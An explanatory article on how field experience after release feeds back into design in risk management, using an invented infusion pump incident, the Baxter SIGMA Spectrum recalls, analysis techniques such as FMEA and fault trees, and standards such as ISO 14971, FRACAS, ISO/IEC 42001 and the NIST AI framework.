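# Feedback from deployment to design in risk management

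## How risk management works and what deployment feedback means

Risk management means finding the ways a product can cause harm and making that harm rarer or less serious. Engineers use it for machinery, aircraft and medical devices, and companies and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the work happens before release, while the design is still cheap to change. Customers then use the product in places and ways that its designers only partly foresaw. What they learn can make the product safer only if it reaches the people who make design decisions.

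### Basic terms

The definitions below follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. An electric kettle serves as the example.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the nearly boiling water in a kettle. Harm is injury or damage, such as a scald on a child's arm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a kettle that often causes small splashes may pose a risk comparable to one that very rarely causes deep burns. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether an event occurs that can cause harm, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the kettle, that means how often a child is in the kitchen while the water is hot, how often the kettle tips over, and whether an adult is close enough to catch it.

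A risk control is a measure, in the design or around it, that lowers a risk. ISO/IEC rank controls in a fixed order. Inherently safe design comes first (for a kettle, a wide, low base that is hard to tip), then guards and protective devices (a locking lid), and finally information for the user (a warning in the booklet). Design comes first because a property of the design tends to go on working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. A kettle with a wide base and a locking lid can still scald someone, because it has to pour boiling water. A "safe" product, in this vocabulary, is one whose residual risk is tolerable by the current values of society, which is a weaker claim than most buyers would assume.

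### From planning to release

Standards divide the risk management process differently, but most share five stages, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveys unsolved problems in managing risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models.

In planning, the kettle's manufacturer decides what the product is for, who is likely to use it and how much risk is acceptable. In identification, it lists the hazards and the events that could turn each one into harm, and keeps this list, with the controls and their status, in a hazard log or risk register. Ziosi and colleagues add that a register should document the assumptions under which the team identified the risks. In analysis, the team estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and in evaluation it compares the estimate with the limit set in planning. If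 the risk is too high, the team moves to reduction, where it adds or improves a control and then repeats the analysis and evaluation. It also has to check that the new control has not created a new risk, as a lid that traps steam might.

In pre-release iteration, the team repeats this loop until it judges the risk acceptable, and the product can then go on sale. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, applied the same loop to the draft of the European Union's AI law and wrote that two rounds seemed "the bare minimum" for a company, one during development and one before deployment. The draft also required companies to evaluate risks they found through monitoring after sale.

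Pre-release iteration draws on tests, calculations, expert judgement and experience with similar products. Even when it is thorough, it can leave a mistaken assumption in place. For example, a team that believes every kettle will stand on a flat worktop can repeat the process ten times without questioning that belief. Deployment feedback adds evidence from actual use. It is the full path from an event observed in use to a revised risk assessment, a decision on the design and a check that any change worked.

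### Six steps from an event to a design

Suppose an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, sounds an alarm because the line between the drug bag and the pump is blocked. The nurse has answered a dozen such alarms since the morning and found nothing wrong in most cases, so she silences this one without checking the line. The patient goes without the drug for twenty minutes. This incident is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. For it to lead to a better pump, someone has to observe it, report it, trace it to a hazard, revise the risk estimate, decide on a design change and verify that change.

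Observation is difficult because the pump records an alarm and a key press, but not whether anyone looked at the line. Glover, Vitoux and colleagues (2018), who were employees of a pump manufacturer, noted in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* that the types and frequencies of actionable pump alarms had largely gone unstudied. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, the report of a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists, cite an intensive care study in which staff faced 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Only 7.6% of the pump alarms pointed to a real problem, compared with 36.2% of alarms from all devices together. Averages can also hide bursts of alerts. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that pump alerts added little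 to the total on a newborn unit, but that they clustered, so one drug in one patient could set off repeated alerts. If nobody observes events of this kind, the manufacturer's original risk estimate stays unchanged. ISO/IEC warn that a product with few or no recorded accidents does not necessarily carry a low risk.

A colleague who does notice still has to report the event to someone who can pass it on to the manufacturer, and she may see no reason to if the patient recovers within the hour. A hospital that keeps the incident to itself can retrain its own staff, but every other hospital with the same pump has to discover the problem independently, possibly through an incident in which the patient does not recover.

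A report can reach the manufacturer and still be lost at the tracing step. The pump sounded its alarm as designed, so the complaints department may well file the case under user error and close it. Someone has to link the report to the hazard log entry for interrupted drug delivery and to the control listed there, an alarm that protects the patient only if someone acts on it. Without that link, the manufacturer has no way to know that separate incidents are one problem. The urgency of an alarm also depends on the drug. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* (Waterson and Bedner, 2019), also from a pump manufacturer, describes how hard it is to separate non-urgent alarms from those on critical drugs that the body clears quickly. Two identical entries in a pump's log can record a nuisance in one case and an emergency in the other.

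Once someone has made the connection, the estimate has to change. Suppose the line blocks in one infusion in 1,000, the alarm always sounds, and the analysis before release assumed that nurses would deal with 99 of every 100 alarms. An unattended blockage should then happen once in 100,000 infusions. If nurses actually deal with only 90 in 100, it happens once in 10,000. The recorded risk is too low by a factor of ten, although no component of the pump has got worse. A manufacturer that does not revise the estimate will keep comparing the old number with its limit and finding the risk acceptable.

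The designers then decide whether to change the pump. They might reduce false alarms, use a distinct alarm sound for urgent drugs, or make the alarm sound again if the flow does not resume. They might also leave the pump unchanged and record why. Feedback does not require a change to the product, but it does require someone with authority over the design to consider the evidence and decide, because otherwise even accurate records have no effect on the design.

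A real recall of Baxter infusion pumps shows how this stage can go, though the fault was in the pumps rather than in nurses ignoring alarms. According to a notice from the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quoted in IVTeam's *Baxter infusion pump recall reported by FDA*, the pumps adjusted their blockage detection after a user acknowledged an alarm. If the user restarted the pump with the line still blocked, it might not alarm again and could appear to be running normally. FDAnews' *FDA Provides Update on Baxter's Recall of Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump* put the number of pumps at 277,450, with 51 serious injuries and three deaths reported over five years that may have been related to the fault. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum* (2022) gives the cause as device design, yet Baxter's first action, in December 2021, was a letter telling hospitals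 to inspect the tubing before pressing the restart key. The letter is defensible as a temporary measure, since it could go out long before new software was ready. It would be harder to defend as a permanent fix, because the fault was in the design and instructions to users are the weakest sort of control.

Baxter later changed the software, and the result shows why verification belongs on the list. The new version produced false blockage alarms, and reports of them rose until the company recalled that version too, in June 2023. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* lists 131 complaints and three serious injuries, and warns that such alarms interrupt treatment and add to clinicians' fatigue. In the interim, the pumps went back to the earlier software, which had the original fault. The FDA (2025) did not clear software and labelling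 changes to address both recalls until July 2025, three and a half years after the first letter, and then for only one of the two pump models. The tests behind that clearance were non-clinical. They are evidence that the pump meets its requirements, but only data from use on the wards can show whether missed blockages and false alarms have both become rarer there.

Monitoring, in the sense of measuring or observing a system in use, covers only the first of these six steps. This is easy to miss because monitoring is the part that produces visible output. A hospital can collect every alarm and key press from every pump it owns and plot them by the hour, but Mamdani and colleagues observe that many healthcare organisations lack the means to turn such data into improvements. They also observe that decision-makers most want to know why staff dismissed an alarm and what they did next. A chart of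 silenced alarms shows neither. Even if it showed both, the manufacturer's risk estimate would not change until somebody sent the chart on and somebody else acted on it.

### The argument in four premises

The charge that conventional risk management neglects deployment feedback rests on four premises.

1. A pre-release assessment rests on assumptions about how people will use the product, in what environment, and how often its parts and controls will fail.
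2. Some of these assumptions are false from the start or cease to hold.
3. Observation in use is needed to show which ones.
4. Conventional frameworks have no dependable procedure that carries such an observation to a decision on the design.

If all four are true, a hazard can persist in a product after people know about it. The nurse, the hospital or a clerk in the complaints department may know about a hazard in a pump while the factory keeps making the pump the same way. The argument establishes only that this can happen, not how often, since a manufacturer without a dependable procedure may still act because of a lawsuit, a regulator or a persistent engineer.

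The easiest of these claims to check is that assessments rest on assumptions, since anyone with access to a company's risk records can look for them. A product that relied entirely on inherently safe design would need fewer assumptions about its users, which is one reason to put such design first, but an infusion pump can rely on it only to a limited extent.

Finding out whether some of the assumptions are false requires comparing predicted and observed rates for each product. In Baxter's first recall, for example, the alarm gave full protection only if users cleared the line before restarting, and the FDA judged this dependence to be a design flaw. However, recalls are a poor guide to how often failures occur because they include only those bad enough for someone to notice.

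The need for observation in use is more open to dispute. ISO/IEC expect designers to allow for predictable human behaviour, and a tester with a half-closed clamp might have found Baxter's original fault on a bench. One can judge the need by checking, for each hazard found after sale, whether a test the manufacturer could reasonably have run would have exposed it earlier. Such tests will usually miss rare events. A trial of 1,000 infusions has about a 1% chance of including an event that happens once in 100,000 infusions. A short trial also seems unlikely to reproduce the weariness of a nurse who has been hearing false alarms for months.

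Most of the disagreement is about whether there is a dependable procedure for feeding experience from deployment back into design. The frameworks do cover the period after release. The medical-device standard ISO 14971, as ISO (2019) summarises it, applies to every phase of a device's life and includes monitoring whether the controls work. The draft that Schuett analysed had its own clause on risks found after sale. Whether such procedures are dependable depends partly on whether the standards oblige a named party to take each step or only to collect information. The other evidence is in companies' records of what share of field reports led to a revised risk estimate, how long the design decision took, and whether anyone checked the result. For the most capable AI models, Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to collect and link data on use and real-world impact so that they can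 inform and correct the risk analysis. Baxter's history could support either side. Reports from hospitals did lead to software changes under a regulator's oversight, but the first repair created a new problem and the second was not cleared until 2025.

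## What the established standards require after release

The fourth premise is that conventional frameworks have no dependable procedure for carrying an observation from use to a design decision. This is a claim about documents, so it can largely be tested by reading them. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company can claim to meet a standard while ignoring every "should" in it. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

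A technique, such as a table of possible failures, is a way of analysing a product as a team understands it at one moment. A framework sets out who does the analysis, when they repeat it and what they do with the result. If a table is out of date, the framework may not have required an update, or it may have required one that nobody made.

### Techniques: a picture at one moment

Engineers began to use structured risk analysis in product development only after the Second World War, according to *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), a white paper by an employee of the manufacturer Philips. The growth of aviation and aerospace and concern about nuclear power plants drove much of the change. Three methods from that period are still widely used. *MS IEC 31010:2021* (Standards Malaysia, 2021), the Malaysian adoption of an international catalogue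 of risk assessment techniques, describes each of them. The infusion pump with the ignored alarm shows how they work.

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team divides the product into elements and records how each might fail, the causes and consequences, and how the failure would be detected. Teams often rank the entries by a risk priority number, which multiplies ratings for the severity of the consequences, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it. Suppose the team rates a blocked pump line 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and, because the pump sounds an alarm, 2 for detection. The risk priority number is 48. If nurses have stopped trusting the alarm, a detection rating of 6 would be more accurate and the number would be 144, but the worksheet will show 48 until somebody edits it. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that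 occurs only when two happen together.

A fault tree starts from the harm, or from an event just short of it, and works backwards. The "top event" here might be that a patient goes without the drug and nobody notices. For that to happen, the line must block and nobody must clear it, so an AND gate joins these two causes. Nobody clears it if the alarm fails or the nurse does not act on it, so an OR gate joins these two. With the pump's assumed rates of blockage and missed alarms, the top event has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. In the tree, each event either happens or does not, and the tree leaves out how events depend on one another over time. It gives the nurse's failure to act a single fixed probability, even if the nurse's responses get worse over a shift full of false alarms.

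The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry. A team that includes designers and operators goes through the design piece by piece and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to quantities such as flow. "No flow" prompts the team to consider a blocked line, and "late" might prompt them to consider a nurse who arrives after twenty minutes. The method explicitly covers human error, which is a strength when analyzing a bedside machine. One of its listed weaknesses is that teams tend to settle on detailed solutions and leave fundamental assumptions unchallenged.

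All three can be useful during operation as well as design, although changes made after a late HAZOP can be expensive. But none includes an instruction to repeat the analysis when something has changed. Newer analyses based on systems theory, which cover unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, have the same limitation. So the claim that feedback is neglected has to be tested against frameworks.

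### General guidance on risk

The ISO/IEC guide that supplied the basic definitions of hazard, risk and harm offers the least guidance on what to do after release. Its loop of assessment and risk reduction ends once the residual risk is tolerable. It places no duty on manufacturers because it is written for the committees that write standards, though a committee that follows it may still include post-release duties in its own standard.

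ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) is much broader, covering risks to the objectives of any kind of organisation, whether or not anyone could get hurt. ISO sensibly advises organisations to plan monitoring and review, define who is responsible, do it at every stage, record the results and provide feedback. Its advice on treating a risk goes further. A treatment plan should name the people accountable for it, the performance measures and the start and finish dates, and monitoring should show that the treatment becomes and remains effective. ISO also warns that a treatment can introduce new risks, as Baxter's revised pump software did.

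An organisation that followed all this advice would have most of the feedback path in place, but none of it is mandatory, and no particular event obliges anyone to reopen an assessment. The results should go into the organisation's "performance management, measurement and reporting activities", which suggests a quarterly report to the board more than a design change. The standard has been in force since 2018, and BSI's *BS ISO 31000:2018* (2018), the British standards body's catalogue entry, lists it as under review.

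IEC 31010, the catalogue of risk assessment techniques, recommends monitoring to compare actual outcomes with those an assessment predicted. It also recommends identifying the inputs that most affect the result and watching those likely to change, so that the team can update the assessment and reconsider decisions if necessary.

The pump shows why this is good advice. The rate of unattended blockages is *b* × (1 − *a*), where *b* is the share of infusions in which the line blocks and *a* is the share of alarms that nurses deal with. If *b* is a tenth higher than the team assumed, the rate is also a tenth higher. If *a* is 90% instead of 99%, a change of about a tenth, the rate is ten times as high. A manufacturer with money to monitor only one of the two should therefore monitor the nurses' response, even though blockages are much easier to count from the pump's log. The catalogue sets no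 deadline for acting on monitoring results and does not assign the task to anyone. It also describes comparing outcomes with predictions mainly as a way to improve future assessments, which may come too late for the product already on the ward.

### ISO 14971 from 2000 to 2019

The charge is harder to sustain against ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The standard applies to a particular product, consists largely of requirements, and has contained a feedback clause since its first full edition.

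The forerunners of ISO 14971 contained no requirements for the period after release. The European standard EN 1441 covered only risk analysis because, as van Vroonhoven explains, it was meant to help manufacturers show that they met the risk analysis requirements of European directives. An international version followed in 1998 with minimal editing. The committee then decided to cover the whole risk management process in one document, and the 2000 edition ended with a very short clause on post-production information.

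In *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019*, Bills quotes that clause and describes how it was expanded, drawing on more than 20 years in the ISO group responsible for the standard. The manufacturer had to evaluate post-production information for relevance to safety, and in particular to check whether there were unrecognised hazards, whether an estimated risk was no longer acceptable, and whether anything else had invalidated the original assessment. The standard's flow chart had an arrow taking the result back to the start of the process, and later editions have kept it.

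The clause gave users too little detail to apply it. National committees asked for more guidance when they voted on the final draft of the 2000 edition, but ISO's rules allowed no further changes by then, so the comments were held for the next edition. That edition, in 2007, extended the clause to the production phase, which the first had omitted, and voters again asked for more detail. In 2013 a separate technical report offered three pages of guidance and a flow chart, but the standard did not refer to it, and according to Bills, hardly anyone knew it existed. The committee did not act fully on the feedback until the 2019 edition, nearly two decades after the first requests. That edition expanded the requirements to about a page and a half and added notes referring readers to the guidance.

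The 2019 text, clause 10, has four parts. The general part requires the manufacturer to set up and document a system to "actively collect and review" information, so waiting for complaints no longer suffices. The part on collection lists sources, which include users, the supply chain, public information about similar products and changes in the state of the art. For the review, the manufacturer has to consider four questions in particular:

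- whether there are hazards or hazardous situations that nobody had recognised
- whether an estimated risk is no longer acceptable
- whether the overall residual risk is no longer acceptable in relation to the device's benefits
- whether the generally acknowledged state of the art has changed

The last part covers what the manufacturer must do if the information proves relevant to safety. It must go back to the risk management file, the set of risk records that the standard requires for each device, and determine whether to assess a new risk, reassess an old one or add risk controls. It may also have to act on devices that customers already own. As with the original controls, the manufacturer must verify that any new control is in place and works, and record the results in the file. Separately, it must consider what the episode implies for the risk management process itself.

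On paper, clause 10 and the rest of the standard cover nearly the whole path from event to verified change. The main gap is the report from the hospital, since a standard for manufacturers cannot oblige a nurse to write one. To its credit, the standard also requires the manufacturer to have methods for collecting and reviewing field information in place before the first device goes on sale, so a company that waits for complaints before setting them up is in breach.

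In the invented pump incident, the standard gives little support to a complaints clerk who closes the case as "user error". It covers misuse that a manufacturer can foresee from "readily predictable human behaviour", and a nurse silencing the thirteenth alarm of the day is surely an example. The manufacturer could try to classify the silenced alarm as "abnormal use", a category in a related usability standard for deliberate acts that are beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. But even abnormal use remains part of the manufacturer's risk management if it was reasonably foreseeable.

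The wording of the review questions is weaker. Suppose the manufacturer's limit is one unattended blockage in 5,000 infusions. The true rate of one in 10,000 is ten times the original estimate but still within the limit, so the manufacturer can correctly answer that the risk has not become unacceptable. The 2000 edition would have caught this case because it included a question about anything else that invalidated the original assessment, but the 2019 list omits that question. The list only says what to check "especially", so a manufacturer can still treat the error as relevant to safety, but the omission gives a careless one an excuse to leave the old estimate in the file.

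The standard also sets no time limit between a report and a decision. It makes the manufacturer responsible and lets the manufacturer's own plan assign the tasks, so the person who reviews field reports may have no authority over the design. The manufacturer can also verify a new control entirely before the changed device reaches a ward, as part of ordinary design validation. Non-clinical tests of this kind supported the clearance of Baxter's second repair. Renewed monitoring should then show whether the repair works in use, but only in the next round of collection and review.

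Top management is the main safeguard against a system that is documented but not followed. It must review the suitability of the risk management process at planned intervals, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/TR 24971:2020* (2023), the Indian adoption of the official guidance, says this review can include "the effectiveness of the feedback loop". An executive could therefore ask how many field reports led to design changes in the past year, although the guidance does not require it.

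### The neighbouring standards on quality and surveillance

ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device manufacturers, covers part of what ISO 14971 leaves open. It makes feedback from production and use a potential input to risk management. It also requires a company to correct the causes of nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) "without undue delay" and to review whether the correction worked. The deadline is vague, but it gives an auditor grounds to object. According to the Indian text, following ISO 14971 can satisfy some of ISO 13485's requirements on product realisation and feedback. But Bills warned companies that changes they had made for ISO 13485 alone would probably fall short of ISO 14971's new clause 10.

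However, a manufacturer can follow ISO 14971 without having a quality management system. According to van Vroonhoven, this is because some countries do not require one from makers of low-risk devices, though European law does. Makers of low-risk devices outside Europe may therefore have a duty to review field information but no system for corrective action.

ISO (2020) added ISO/TR 20416, a technical report on post-market surveillance, meaning a manufacturer's organised collection and review of experience with a product after sale. It starts from the premise that some residual risk always remains, because individual units vary, wards differ and people use devices in unforeseen ways. The output of surveillance "can" serve as input to risk management and to product realisation, the stage that includes design. The report does not specify what regulations may then require the manufacturer to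 do. Its annex with examples of data sources runs to about eleven pages, while the clause on the interface with other processes takes up roughly one. The page count is weak evidence, since a document about surveillance will naturally dwell on data, but the report does give manufacturers far more help with collecting field data than with deciding what to change in response.

ISO confirmed the 2019 edition of ISO 14971 in March 2025, so clause 10 remains the current text.

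### FRACAS, an older closed cycle

Reliability engineers had a stricter process well before ISO 14971 existed. The failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) was a standard part of US military procurement by the 1980s, and the Department of Defense issued a dedicated standard for it, MIL-STD-2155, in 1985. FRACAS was a closed loop designed to stop failures from recurring.

The process starts with a report on a failure and the conditions in which it happened. Engineers look for the cause, dismantling the failed part if necessary, and propose a corrective action. A failure review board, whose members have the authority to get changes made, considers the analysis and the proposal. The report stays open until the corrective action is in place and there is evidence that it works.

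ISO 14971 requires a system, and an auditor has to make an overall judgement about whether it works. A FRACAS is easier to check because each failure has a status. Anyone with access to the records can count the open reports, see how long each has waited and find out which step is delaying it. If a design decision is never made, the report stays open and the omission is visible.

FRACAS is therefore a counter-example to the claim that conventional engineering has no procedure for this. However, its trigger is a failure, which ordinarily means that an item did not perform as specified. The alarm on the invented pump sounded as specified, and the harm came from a wrong assumption about how nurses would respond, so a strict FRACAS might never open a report, though it would for a burnt-out display lamp. FRACAS also benefited from its military setting, where the customer owns the equipment, employs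 the people who maintain it and can write the reporting duty into the contract. A pump manufacturer with thousands of hospitals as customers has no comparable power over the people who see its product fail.

### Frameworks for AI

The two main international standards for managing AI risks resemble the general risk management documents more than they resemble ISO 14971. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance that adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its structure, including the clause on monitoring and review. It therefore shares the main weakness of ISO 31000, because it recommends feedback without requiring anyone to act on it.

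ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI, and auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. When it finds a nonconformity, it must react, consider how to remove the cause, take any action needed, review whether the action worked and keep records of these steps.

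This corrective-action cycle resembles FRACAS and has a similar blind spot. If a chatbot gives harmful advice but the organisation has met all its own requirements, there may be no nonconformity to correct. The standard also applies to the management system, so a company could respond to an incident by revising a procedure or retraining staff without changing the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that both standards deal mainly with narrow AI systems, since most of the work on the standards predates general-purpose models.

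The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its opening part, *Framing Risk* (2023), gives three reasons for deployment feedback: risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, some risks stay latent until a system changes, and the organisation that develops a system often does not know how others will use it. It also sets a condition for stopping, which is rare in these texts. An organisation whose system is already causing severe harm, or poses a catastrophic risk, should safely halt work on it and take it out of use until the risk is under control.

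The core of the framework is a list of outcomes that an organisation should aim for, including plans for monitoring after deployment and processes for tracking and responding to incidents. One outcome is a mechanism for the team that developed or deployed a system to regularly incorporate feedback into its design, after someone has judged the merits of that feedback. Few of the other documents name design so directly as the destination for feedback. But the framework, which NIST is now revising, is voluntary and sets no time limits, and an organisation decides how far to pursue each outcome.

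Proposals for general-purpose AI also tend to leave out the post-release stage, even when their authors consider it important. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, wrote that assessing and reducing risk "should be ongoing, even after placement on the market". Their process diagram runs from a trained model to a decision on whether to release it, and they acknowledge that it does not detail any post-release steps. The diagram's caption does mention that one step can vary with the monitoring strategy, and their catalogue has entries on monitoring and post-deployment practices.

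The diagram matters because the paper is meant for direct use in technical standards. The text of its process section and its catalogue are in the public domain so that committees can copy them freely. A committee that modelled its process on the diagram would get one that ends at release, whereas the flow chart in ISO 14971 has had its return arrow since 2000. Ziosi and colleagues also left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems, to keep the scope manageable. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but if every paper postpones the period after release for lack of space, standards writers will have less material on it to draw on.

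### How far the charge holds

The table compares the frameworks. "Requires" marks what an organisation must do to meet a framework, and "recommends" marks what it may leave out.

| Framework | Feedback steps | Trigger | Deadline | Owner | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | None for manufacturers | None | None | None | None |
| ISO 31000 | Recommends observation, feedback, treatment and a check of its effect | Planned or periodic review | Dates in the organisation's treatment plan | Risk owners | Records and monitoring results |
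| IEC 31010 | Recommends comparing outcomes with predictions and updating the assessment | Periodic review or a change in an important input | None | None | Updated records |
| ISO 14971 | Requires collection, review, reassessment where needed, a decision on controls and verification of new ones | Information relevant to safety | None | Manufacturer, with review by top management | Entries in the risk management file |
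| ISO/IEC 23894 | Recommends much the same as ISO 31000, for AI | As ISO 31000 | As ISO 31000 | As ISO 31000 | As ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires monitoring, repeated assessment, corrective action and a check of its effect | Planned intervals, significant change or nonconformity | Intervals that the organisation sets | Roles that top management assigns | Documented results |
| NIST AI framework | Recommends monitoring, incident response and bringing feedback into design | Incidents, errors and user feedback | None | Roles that the organisation defines | Documented responses |
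| FRACAS | Requires reporting, analysis, correction and verification | A failure | Set by contract or plan | Failure review board | A closed report |

Conventional risk management does not stop at release, so the simplest form of the charge is false. For more than twenty years, ISO 14971 has required manufacturers to feed field information back into the risk assessment, and FRACAS is even older. A critic who cites an old FMEA worksheet as evidence is blaming the technique for a missing process that a framework should supply.

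The narrower claim in premise 4 is better supported. Most of the texts are more specific about gathering information than about the design decision that should follow. Apart from FRACAS, none of them requires that each observation go to people with power over the design and that the case stay open until they have decided and someone has checked the result. ISO 14971 comes closest, but a manufacturer can satisfy much of its wording with a careful review that takes three years.

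ISO 14971 applies to both bandages and pacemakers, so no single deadline for design decisions would suit every device. Acceptable levels of risk also differ between devices, so the standard does not specify them and instead requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria in advance and judge the device against them. It could likewise require the manufacturer to state in its plan how long a safety-related report may wait for a design decision and who makes that decision. An auditor could then compare the plan with the dates in the file.

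Under such a rule, as under FRACAS, people who have to close reports on time may close them too easily, because "no change needed" is the quickest decision to write down. The rule would work only if the manufacturer also had to record its reasons and revisit them when new reports came in. It would also depend on manufacturers following the text, and how well they follow the current one is a separate question.

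## Where feedback fails in practice

It is harder to find out what manufacturers do than what the standards require, because risk management files are confidential and few outsiders apart from inspectors and auditors read them. Medical devices are a fair place to look because ISO 14971 has required feedback from the field since 2000, so the lack of a rule cannot explain why a device company neglects it.

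### What inspectors and practitioners report

Thomas Peter inspects device manufacturers for the FDA. According to RAPS's *MedCon* (2023), a conference report from a professional body for regulatory specialists, he told manufacturers that some of them write the risk management file during design and then fail to update it when the device goes into production. He said the agency saw this "more often than we would like". In some companies, the quality data showed recurring complaints about a problem that the file did not address. In others, the file listed the risk, but the harm occurred more often than the file stated. Some companies had no procedure for updating the file, and others had one but did not follow it. Peter also found thresholds for corrective action based on how often a problem occurred, not how severe it was, so a rare but deadly fault might never trigger corrective action.

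An auditor can easily spot a missing procedure, but finding one that is being ignored means comparing the complaints with the file, which takes longer and requires access to both. Peter gave no counts, and an inspector may well see troubled companies more often than others. His account shows that these failures are familiar, but not what share of manufacturers have them.

US law may have contributed to these failures. Peter (2022), in *Use of Production and Post-Production Information in Risk Management*, pointed out that the quality regulation then in force used the word "risk" only once, in its clause on validating a design. The FDA set out its wider expectations in the preamble, so a company that read only the regulation could conclude that risk analysis belonged only to design. A new regulation based on ISO 13485 replaced the old one in February 2026, and it is too early to expect much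 evidence of its effect.

Peter's slides include a teaching example of an update done properly. A manufacturer of intravenous catheters had recorded that a component coming apart could cause only negligible harm. While checking the FDA's public database of adverse events, it learned of a case that had seriously injured a patient. The recorded severity was too low, and the manufacturer had to add controls to bring the risk back down. It might have waited a long time to learn this from the complaints it received.

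People on the manufacturers' side describe similar trouble. For a study in the *International Journal of Quality & Reliability Management*, researchers interviewed twelve risk management experts from Ireland, the UK and the US about applying ISO 14971 since its 2019 revision. Feedback from production and use was one of the two main difficulties, along with weighing benefits against risks. The researchers called on companies to build post-market surveillance into risk management and to seek out information instead of relying on complaints and incident reports. Clause 10 of the standard already requires this, so companies are struggling to meet an existing duty. Twelve interviews cannot show how common the difficulty is, but the experts' accounts match what the inspector saw.

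### Causes, and the steps they block

Many events are never reported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely anyone was to report it. When the office followed up in 1989, it still found serious shortcomings, although the rule requiring manufacturers to report was by then fully in force. Congress responded in 1990 with a law that requires hospitals to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

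These figures are decades old and predate the law, so they do not give today's reporting rate. The law also leaves a large gap. It would not require the nurse who silenced the pump's alarm to report anything, because her patient recovered. A manufacturer's main problem is not knowing how many events go unreported. Five reports could mean 500 events if hospitals report 1% of them, or 50 if they report 10%. Statistical corrections need some estimate of that percentage. The finding about severity is worse, because a file built from such reports will understate how badly people are hurt as well as how often. The most likely explanation for this finding is that a serious event exposes staff and the hospital to blame.

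Even when reports do arrive, the manufacturer may not know how many times the device was used, and without that number it cannot revise the risk estimate. Suppose a pump manufacturer hears of all 40 unattended blockages that occur in a year. If its pumps run 400,000 infusions a year, the rate is one in 10,000. If they run four million, it is one in 100,000, exactly what the original analysis predicted. The manufacturer knows how many pumps it has sold, but one pump may run day and night in intensive care while another sits in a cupboard. In Baxter's first recall, there were 51 serious injuries among 277,450 pumps, or about one for every 5,400 pumps over five years, but nobody can convert that into a risk per infusion without knowing the number of infusions. A rise in complaints is also ambiguous, because sales may have risen too. A reviewer who cannot show that the rate has changed can therefore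 defend leaving the old estimate alone.

Tracing a report to a hazard is difficult when complaints and design belong to separate departments. Complaints staff have cases to close, and the designers may already be working on the next model. Inspectors see the result when recurring complaints are missing from risk files, as Peter found. In another of his teaching examples, the departments work together. A manufacturer of patient monitors notices at a routine review that more customers are complaining about inaccurate readings. Its investigators examine returned devices and find that moisture has damaged a component. The company adds an entry to the risk file, changes the design and confirms that the change works. It probably also has to recall the monitors it already sold.

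Suppliers are even further from the product in use. The company that makes a pump's pressure sensor may sell the same part to several manufacturers, and could recognise a pattern of failures that none of them would see alone. But it needs their field data to do so, and they have little commercial reason to share it. Information about components can also fail to reach the manufacturer's own engineers. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) draws on interviews with five people, including a cyber-security expert who worked on vehicles. The expert described a car braking system with around 20 sensors, each using machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off the brakes believed that the vehicle contained no machine learning. If one of these sensors malfunctioned on the road, those engineers would not know to consider machine learning as a possible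 cause.

Fear of liability discourages people from putting things in writing. The same expert said that engineers sign on the understanding that they will go to court when the accident happens. Crabtree and colleagues also found that many of their project partners would not discuss the risks of their AI work on the record, and the device company would do so only under a non-disclosure agreement. Reluctance to talk to researchers does not prove that people stay silent inside a company, but anyone writing a memo that puts a risk at ten times the approved figure will know it could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Peter argues instead that monitoring puts a company in a "more defensible" position at an inspection, because it can give reasons for what it did. Records do help a company if it acted on them, but they hurt it if it measured a problem and did nothing. A company that does not intend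 to act is therefore better off not measuring.

Finally, changing a design is slower and more expensive if the change reopens approval. The device company's research director told Crabtree and colleagues that whenever the regulatory department takes part in a discussion, it asks whether a change alters the intended use. If it does, the regulator may require a clinical trial and a new application, which can take up to a year and a half. Some of his colleagues were already "getting very scared" of what the regulator might ask for. He also said that the regulator kept the company under control and that some of the company's solutions would otherwise be rather more creative, so he was not simply asking for looser rules. But a company in this position has a reason to prefer a warning in the manual or a small software adjustment to a redesign, even when the redesign is the better control.

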